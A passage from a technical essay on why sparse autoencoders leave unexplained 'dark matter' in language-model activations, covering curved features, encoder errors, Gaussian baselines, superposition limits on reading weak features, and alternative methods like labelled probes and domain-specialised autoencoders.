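It is unclear how much of the residual comes from dense features. Autoencoders had already learned the latents in this study, so the latents are evidence that dense features exist, but not evidence that many more remain undiscovered. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy combinations of sparse features, which is close to what we would expect if an autoencoder used latents to reconstruct a tail of weak features.

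### Curved features

A feature with a continuous range of values can leave an error even if the dictionary has many latents for it. For example, if a feature's value is a point on a circle, and the dictionary divides the circle into eight arcs and reconstructs each point as the average of its arc, about 5% of the variance is left unexplained. By the earlier formula, a linear function of the activation can predict only 5% of that error, so 95% of it would count as nonlinear error, even though the activation contains no noise and the dictionary has found the feature.

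Such an error would not necessarily pass the squared-length test. Points on opposite sides of the circle cancel in any linear reading, so a linear probe can't tell from the circle alone when the feature is active. The probe can predict the size of the error only if another feature tends to be active at the same time.

Larger dictionaries could keep splitting a curved feature into smaller pieces. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss fell only as about n^(−0.05), where n is the number of latents, which is almost as slow as the rate Gao and colleagues measured for Gaussian noise. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the features also varied in strength, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, probably because the autoencoders used a pair of opposite latents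 for each axis.

Real dictionaries provide some evidence against extreme division. Latents that share a small surface should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, but relatively few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had a very close neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined further, those neighbours had never fired in 250 million tokens. Large numbers of latents are therefore unlikely to be crowded onto a few low-dimensional surfaces, but there could still be many moderately curved features with a few latents each.

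### Errors made by the encoder

The dictionary may contain the right directions while the encoder selects the wrong ones. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and replaced the encoder with *gradient pursuit*, a slower procedure that selects latents one at a time and adjusts their values as it goes. With the same number of active latents, total FVU fell by 3–5%, while the nonlinear error hardly changed. Using the existing directions better therefore recovers only a little of the missing variance, although gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best combination.

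A poor encoder could also have kept the right directions out of the dictionary during training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) trains an autoencoder that subtracts each chosen direction from the activation before looking for the next. Each step is linear in what remains, but the whole sequence isn't linear in the original activation, so it can detect features that a standard encoder can't read with a single matrix. The paper suggests that such features may account for some dark matter. The gradient pursuit experiment can't test this, because it used a dictionary trained with a standard encoder.

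Reconstructions from other dictionaries in the same model also predict some of the error. Engels and colleagues predicted the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from reconstructions of the previous layer and of the two components that write to layer 20. Each reconstruction predicted between 6% and 10% of the error's variance. If the error were noise independent of everything those dictionaries had learned, they would predict none of it, so at least this much of the error is related to known latents elsewhere in the model.

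### Why the null baseline matters

Most of these results would be easier to interpret if we knew what Gaussian data would have given. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the random-transformer study mentioned earlier, shows how much a baseline can change the conclusion. It compares Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with copies that have random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar reconstruction errors as well as similar interpretability scores.

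As another control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh Gaussian noise. Interpretability scores then fell to about chance, and the activations were often much harder to reconstruct. The random models had done well partly because each token still had its own fixed vector. The random models' latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those of trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

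The same study shows that a network can create sparse-looking structure from noise. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian data through a small random network and trained autoencoders on the output. At a given reconstruction error, these autoencoders were almost as sparse as ones trained on the same network's output for data with real sparse features. A non-Gaussian residual would therefore not prove that the model had learned features.

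*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a different baseline by freezing part of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Some of the frozen dictionaries have directions drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so they contain no information about individual features. Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at editing the model's behaviour in only 20 and at detecting concepts with a single latent in only 21. Shi and colleagues quote automated interpretability scores of 0.87 for frozen dictionaries and 0.90 for trained ones. So interpretable latents in a dictionary trained on the residual would be weak evidence that its directions are real features.

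### The missing control

A more direct test would be to fit an autoencoder or ICA to the SAE residual, and fit the same method to Gaussian vectors with the same covariance. If the residual were Gaussian, the two fits would give similar results on new data. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, or a direct test of whether SAE residuals are Gaussian.

The nearest published example concerns whole activations in image models. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from two such models and on Gaussian vectors with matching covariance.

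| Model and layer | Data | FVU | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, layer 11 | Real | 0.096 | 223 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | Gaussian | 0.106 | 819 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | Real | 0.045 | 76 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | Gaussian | 0.074 | 376 |

For SigLIP, the autoencoders reconstructed Gaussian data almost as well as real activations, but used nearly four times as many active latents to do so. Reporting only FVU would have hidden most of this difference. A comparison on the residual should therefore fix the number of active latents or report it with the error. Controls that match only the overall mean and spread, like those in the toy experiments of Heap and colleagues, would not be enough because unequal variances by themselves make data easier to reconstruct.

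Two further controls would address objections raised above. The first would rescale each Gaussian vector to the length of the real residual at some token, so that differences in error size between contexts couldn't be mistaken for features. The second would add Gaussian noise to the reconstructions and run the autoencoder on the sums. An autoencoder discards firings below its threshold, which leaves non-Gaussian traces of features it has learned in the residual. This control would measure how large those traces are.

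Detecting a weak feature can also take fewer tokens in the residual than in whole activations. If the autoencoder has removed 80% of the variance along the feature's direction and left the feature intact, the standard deviation of everything else is about 2.2 times smaller, so t is 2.2 times larger. Detection then takes about 125 times fewer tokens using skewness and 625 times fewer using kurtosis. A feature with p = 0.01 and t = 0.2 in the whole activation needs roughly 25 billion tokens there, even with its direction known, but only about 200 million in the residual.

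## Can weak features be read or found by other means?

An observer who has only the activations must infer a feature's direction from their distribution, but a model's later layers don't have to. Training adjusts their weights to improve the model's predictions, and this can align a neuron's weights with a feature that is almost undetectable in the distribution. Rotating a Gaussian tail doesn't change its distribution, but it changes that neuron's input at each token, so the rotation argument doesn't apply to the model itself.

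Later layers still have to read each feature through the interference from all the others, which limits how weak a useful feature can be. An observer can use labels, carefully chosen text or the model's weights as well as the distribution of activations.

### How weak a feature can the model read?

Suppose 100 features of size 1 are active in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and their directions are random. Any two directions then typically overlap by 0.016. The cross-talk variance given earlier, s/d, is 100/4096, so the reading of any other feature has a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or 0.16. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the exact distribution of such readings for random directions and find interference of the same order.

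A feature of size 1 therefore has an amplitude ratio t of 6.4, and one of size 0.1 has a ratio of 0.64. If each fires on one token in a thousand, a typical reading of 1 along the first feature's direction multiplies the odds that it is active by about 800 million. A typical reading of 0.1 along the second feature's direction multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. At a single token, the weaker feature is therefore below the noise for the model's later layers too, even if their weights are perfectly aligned with its direction.

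A later layer could pool evidence across tokens, but correlations between activations would limit the gain. If the weak feature stays on for 100 tokens and the cross-talk is independent at each, averaging the readings raises t from 0.64 to 6.4. If the cross-talk instead has a correlation of one half between any two tokens, averaging can't remove more than half of its variance, and t never exceeds about 0.9. Lubana, Rager and colleagues report in *Priors in Time* (2025) that the previous 500 activations in a text can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. In 4,096 dimensions, 500 unrelated random vectors would account for about 12%.

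Pooling across features works if they fire together. The sum of 100 features of size 0.1 in nearly perpendicular directions has length 1, so a neuron aligned with the sum can read the group as easily as a single feature of size 1. The group is then effectively one strong feature, which ICA or a sparse autoencoder could find. If the 100 features fire independently, adding their readings doesn't help, because the variation in their total and the cross-talk both grow as the square root of the number of features.

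Weak features also make strong ones harder to read. With 10,000 features of size 0.1 active alongside the 100 strong ones, the cross-talk variance doubles and t for a strong feature drops from 6.4 to 4.5.

### Reading many features at once

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes representing features linearly, as in x = Σ s_i w_i, from reading them linearly. Reading them linearly, or linear accessibility, requires a fixed *probe vector* for each feature, whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value to within some error.

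They prove that linear reading needs many more dimensions if it must work for every combination of k active features. In the example with 100 active features, overlaps of 0.016 usually cancel, but if they all had the same sign, they would add up to 1.6, more than the signal. To rule this out, the overlaps must be smaller than the allowed error divided by k. The number of dimensions must then grow roughly as k², while nonlinear methods can recover the features when the number of dimensions is roughly proportional to k.

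Most combinations are much kinder than the worst one. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* proves that, without other noise, linear reading succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

where m is the total number of features and ε is the allowed error. For a million features with 100 active, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 15,000 dimensions. Reading a feature of size 0.1 among features of size 1 calls for an error of about 0.05, which raises the figure to 1.5 million. The formula gives a sufficient number of dimensions, not the minimum, and it covers all million readings at once. A real layer may need far fewer readings, but the required dimension still grows with the inverse square of the amplitude.

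Li and colleagues study a harder task, in which a layer computes, for every pair of features, whether both are active. For the same million features, their leading-order formulas give between 21,000 and 29,000 dimensions, depending on the threshold and on how they count errors. Errors tend to come in groups because one inflated reading affects every pair that includes that feature, so it can take more dimensions to make the average number of errors negligible than to make zero errors likely.

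Garg and colleagues show that a good probe vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the *other* features, so it doesn't have to point along the feature it reads. Suppose half of a weak feature's squared length lies in directions where the background has a standard deviation of 0.16, and half in directions where the standard deviation is ten times smaller. For a feature of size 0.1, reading along its own direction gives t = 0.9, but a probe that concentrates on the low-noise directions gives t = 4.5. A feature that looks weak along its own direction may therefore be easy for the model to read, and its probe vector could be very different from the direction an autoencoder's decoder would need.

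A nonlinear decoder can do better by identifying strong features first and subtracting them. If only 100 features of size 0.1 remain, the cross-talk falls to 0.016 and each of them has t = 6.4. If 10,000 remain, the cross-talk is still 0.16, so subtraction helps only when fairly few weak features remain. The high-probability paper tested two such decoders on Qwen3 4B, with 32 active latents each. A standard TopK autoencoder increased the model's prediction loss by 0.100, while one that subtracted latents one at a time increased it by 0.041. A decoder that repeatedly revised all its estimates increased it by 0.132 after 16 rounds. All three explained about 99.9% of the variance, so their reconstruction errors showed almost none of this difference. In the paper's artificial data, active features had to be at least 0.1 in size before normalisation because smaller ones would be hard to tell from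 interference.

### Does the model use what autoencoders miss?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with autoencoder reconstructions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence. The divergence was about 2 to 4.5 times as large as for random errors of the same length. This suggested that autoencoders were losing something particularly important to the model's predictions.

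Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but argued that the comparison was unfair because random errors spread equally over all directions, including many in which activations hardly vary. As a fairer baseline, they used the differences between pairs of vectors drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These errors had about the same effect as the autoencoder's, although the match varied between layers. At layer 6, the effects were nearly equal for autoencoders with several levels of sparsity.

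Differences between pairs of real activations also had almost the same effect as differences between the Gaussian vectors. The Gaussian vectors contain no information about individual features beyond the covariance, so this experiment gives no reason to think that autoencoder errors are unusually rich in features. It doesn't show that the errors are Gaussian either, because two kinds of error can do equal damage on average while removing different information.

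Lee and Heimersheim also varied the length of the errors. Small errors had little effect, and beyond a certain length the effect grew roughly in proportion to length. A single weak feature might therefore change the output very little, unless later layers are especially sensitive to its direction.

Studies of *circuits*, the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, give stronger evidence that the SAE residual matters. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) examined how Pythia 70M matches verbs to their subjects, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They treated each latent and each autoencoder's error as a component of the model. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 components preserved most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons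 were needed to preserve half of it.

The paper's autoencoder errors made up only 1–15% of the variance, but removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing them from attention and MLP outputs did less harm. *RelP* (2025) repeated the test with a different way of selecting components and found the same pattern.

But removing a few latents also destroyed performance, even when Marks and colleagues left all the errors in place. The errors were necessary for the task but not sufficient. Removing them might have hurt performance because they contain information about the subject, or because their removal pushes the activations away from the values that later layers normally receive. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether any lost information was in strong features or weak ones.

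The unpredictable part of the residual also does damage. In the decomposition by Engels and colleagues, this nonlinear error caused a share of the increase in prediction loss proportional to its size. Shi and colleagues point out a related problem with newer circuit methods, which replace parts of a large model with latents and then add the errors back. Adding the errors back guarantees that the replacement matches the original model on the chosen text, so the match doesn't show that the latents account for the behaviour.

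*End-to-end* autoencoders are trained on how much they change the model's predictions, rather than on reconstruction error alone. Lee and Heimersheim note that these autoencoders generally reconstruct activations poorly but change the predictions little. Much of the variance in the activations may therefore be unnecessary for predicting the next token, although an end-to-end autoencoder may also lead later layers to reach similar predictions in a different way.

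### What other information can reveal

Each of the following methods uses information that the overall distribution of activations lacks.

| Method | Extra information | Rare, strong features | Common, weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | Which tokens have a chosen property | Needs few labelled firings | Can find the direction with many labels |
| Specialised autoencoder | Text from a chosen domain | Helps a great deal | Helps little |
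| Gradients and weights | Effects on the model's output | Helps if the text contains the feature | Could help, but weights mix features |
| Covariance changes | Several different datasets | Helps if the firing rate changes | Works in principle |
| Added dense part | Room for properties that aren't sparse | Helps indirectly | Reduces background without separating features |

### Labelled probes

A *labelled probe* starts from a property that someone has marked in the text. The simplest kind subtracts the average activation without the property from the average activation with it. If the property corresponds to one feature and everything else is balanced between the two groups, the difference points along that feature's direction. This method uses the mean, so it works equally well when the background is exactly Gaussian.

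In a whitened layer with d dimensions, estimating a feature's direction to a cosine similarity of 0.9 takes about 4.3d/t² labelled firings, provided there are many more tokens without the feature than with it. With 4,096 dimensions, this gives the 44 firings mentioned earlier for feature A (t = 20). Feature B (t = 0.2, active on three tokens in ten) needs about 2 million labelled tokens, allowing for its high firing rate, compared with an estimated 600 billion tokens for a fast search without labels. Halving t quadruples the labelled data needed, but multiplies the data needed for a skewness-based search by 64.

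B is hard to read even when its direction is known. On a balanced set of tokens, the best threshold along that direction would correctly tell whether B is active only 54% of the time.

Small imbalances in the labelled text can also distort a probe for a weak feature. If a strong feature with t = 6.4 fires 3 percentage points more often among the tokens labelled as having B, the imbalance shifts the average by 0.2, as much as B itself does. A probe that accounts for other known features can reduce this problem but can't correct for features that nobody has identified.

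Marks and colleagues give an extreme example with short biographies. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so the labels were correct but matched gender as well as profession. On a balanced set, the classifier's output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

Probes also require someone to think of the property first. Garg and colleagues cite successful probes for sentiment and for the state of a game. Such probes can test whether a model represents a known property, but they can't list the model's unknown weak features.

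### Training on a narrow domain

Training a *specialised autoencoder* requires only a rough idea of the subject. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a few examples from a domain, search a large corpus for similar text, and continue training a general autoencoder on what they find. This makes features that are rare in ordinary text fire more often.

For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from scientific papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from a general web corpus. They compared the resulting autoencoder with one further trained on the whole corpus. At a given number of active latents, the specialised one preserved the model's predictions on physics text better, and its latents covered more of the rare physics words. Searching by meaning worked better than matching words, particularly when the test text was in a different format.

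Marks and colleagues had improved the biography classifier by removing latents related to gender. Muhamed and colleagues also repeated this with autoencoders specialised on 8 million tokens found using five example biographies.

| Dictionary | Accuracy on the worst group | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
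| Specialised, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The improvement of 12.5 percentage points almost disappeared once Muhamed and colleagues retrained the classifier. Much more of the improvement remained with the smaller dictionaries, but that comparison favours the specialised dictionary. The researchers made the smaller general dictionary by discarding seven-eighths of its latents, and they trained only the specialised version further after the cut.

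The specialised dictionary used 908 latents on this task, compared with 602 for the general one. The new latents accounted for some of the effect that had been attributed to errors in the circuit, so at least part of the functionally important residual came from features the general dictionary lacked.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a training objective that gives extra weight to tokens with large errors. It improved coverage of rare concepts but slightly raised the average error. This should help with features like A, since missing A adds about 400 to a squared length of roughly 4,096 in a whitened layer. Missing B adds only 0.04, so it would barely affect the objective.

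Using text from a narrow domain could indirectly help with weak features by reducing background noise, because a feature that is always on within the domain adds a constant to every activation instead of variation. But if the weak feature is always on too, the method misses it. The method is also limited by the choice of examples, since an unrepresentative set leads the search to the wrong text.

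### Gradients and downstream weights

The *gradient* of an output with respect to an activation shows how much a small change in each direction would affect that output. Marks and colleagues multiply gradients by the differences between activations on two inputs to estimate the effects of many components at once. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The method can detect a low-variance direction if the output is sensitive to it, but it ranks components that the researchers have already defined and doesn't divide the error into new features.

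Gradients can also guide autoencoder training. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) write in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* that this requires many computationally intensive backward passes, and that inserting the resulting reconstructions still increases the model's prediction loss considerably. They instead left the autoencoder unchanged and made small adjustments to the language model around it. For Gemma Scope autoencoders, this removed 30–55% of the increase in loss. Part of the increase can therefore be avoided without recovering the missing features, but the adjusted model may no longer compute its answers the way the original does.

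End-to-end training doesn't necessarily produce more influential latents either. Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's activations along the directions of inactive latents and found that directions from end-to-end autoencoders affected the output no more than directions from ordinary ones.

Feature directions can't be read directly from the input weights of the next layer's neurons when features far outnumber those neurons. A layer with 4,096 dimensions may contain millions of features but often feeds only about 16,000 neurons. Each neuron's weights then combine the probe vectors for many features, and separating them is another superposition problem.

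In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined how hard such weights are to interpret. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated the about 331 million direct connections, or *virtual weights*, between its tokens, positions, latents and outputs. Because these connections all pass through the same 256 dimensions, a useful one can create unwanted ones.

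For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. A smaller weight is more useful because it helps complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" with a final "E".

Turner and colleagues measured a weight's *helpfulness* by removing it and recording how the prediction loss changed. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so size alone was a poor guide to helpfulness. For the outputs of "IN", the virtual weights looked roughly Gaussian, but their estimated effects on the predictions varied by ten orders of magnitude.

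Sorting by estimated effect worked much better. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect increased the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. But there was a long tail of slightly useful weights. By the team's estimates, 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. A model can therefore benefit from a large number of small contributions, though these were connections between units, not features of an activation.

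Turner and colleagues knew the tokens and outputs in advance and used a trained dictionary for the rest. Their method doesn't discover missing features, but it could test whether a candidate direction has useful connections. It also needs a lot of data, since measuring helpfulness reliably took about a billion tokens even in this tiny model.

### Changes of covariance between datasets

A Gaussian's covariance doesn't determine its feature directions, but two different covariances can. Suppose the same d features occur in two datasets with different variances. If W contains their directions, the covariances are

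Σ₁ = W D₁ Wᵀ and Σ₂ = W D₂ Wᵀ,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of feature variances. Then Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = W D₂D₁⁻¹ W⁻¹, whose eigenvectors are the feature directions if every feature's variance changes by a different factor. The features can be exactly Gaussian.

Two datasets aren't enough when there are more features than dimensions. A million directions in 4,096 dimensions have about 4 billion unknown coordinates, while each covariance matrix supplies 8.4 million numbers. The feature variances are also unknown, so an observer would need more than 550 datasets with different mixtures of features just to have as many equations as unknowns.

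A single feature is easier to find by comparing two datasets if nothing else changes between them. Suppose a feature with t = 1 fires on one token in a thousand in the first dataset and one in a hundred in the second. This raises the variance along its direction by 0.009. The direction begins to emerge from sampling noise with about 100 million tokens per dataset, compared with 260 billion for a fast search based on skewness. But a strong feature with t = 6.4 would cause the same change in variance if its firing rate rose by only 2 in 10,000. Comparing real datasets would therefore mostly reveal changes in strong features, unless the observer could remove those features or match the texts very closely.

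*From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies a related idea to language models within one dataset. It divides activations into regions and gives each region its own mean and a few directions of variation. It models each region as a Gaussian, so the rotation problem also arises within each region. Variation outside those directions goes into a noise term shared by all regions, and most weak features would end up there. Comparing the covariances of different regions could in principle determine some feature directions, provided the same features vary by different amounts in each region.

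### Dictionaries with a dense part

Sparse latents are inefficient at capturing variation spread over many dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves that if Gaussian noise is spread equally over k perpendicular directions, a code with K active latents can capture only a fraction on the order of K log k / k of it. With 32 active latents and 4,096 directions, this is about 7%. Adding a *dense part*, which can use all its directions at every token, would avoid using sparse latents for this noise.

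How much this helps depends on how the noise is distributed across dimensions. A dense part with 100 dimensions could capture most of the noise if it varies mainly in those dimensions, but only 2.4% if it is spread evenly over 4,096. With enough dimensions, the dense part could reconstruct everything, but it would then give no information about individual features.

Lubana and colleagues use context to decide what belongs in the dense part. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, predicts part of each activation from earlier activations and represents the rest with sparse latents. They argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders treat each token independently, although activations vary in more dimensions as a text continues. The predictable part tracked events in stories and changes of speaker in conversations, and correctly parsed sentences whose beginnings suggest the wrong grammatical structure.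 Standard autoencoders did worse on these tasks.

Separating the predictable part could also make some weak features easier to find, because it reduces the background noise, as subtracting an autoencoder's reconstruction does. This works only for features that carry new information at each token. A weak feature that stays on throughout a passage would go into the predictable part, which keeps its contribution but mixes it with everything else that persists.
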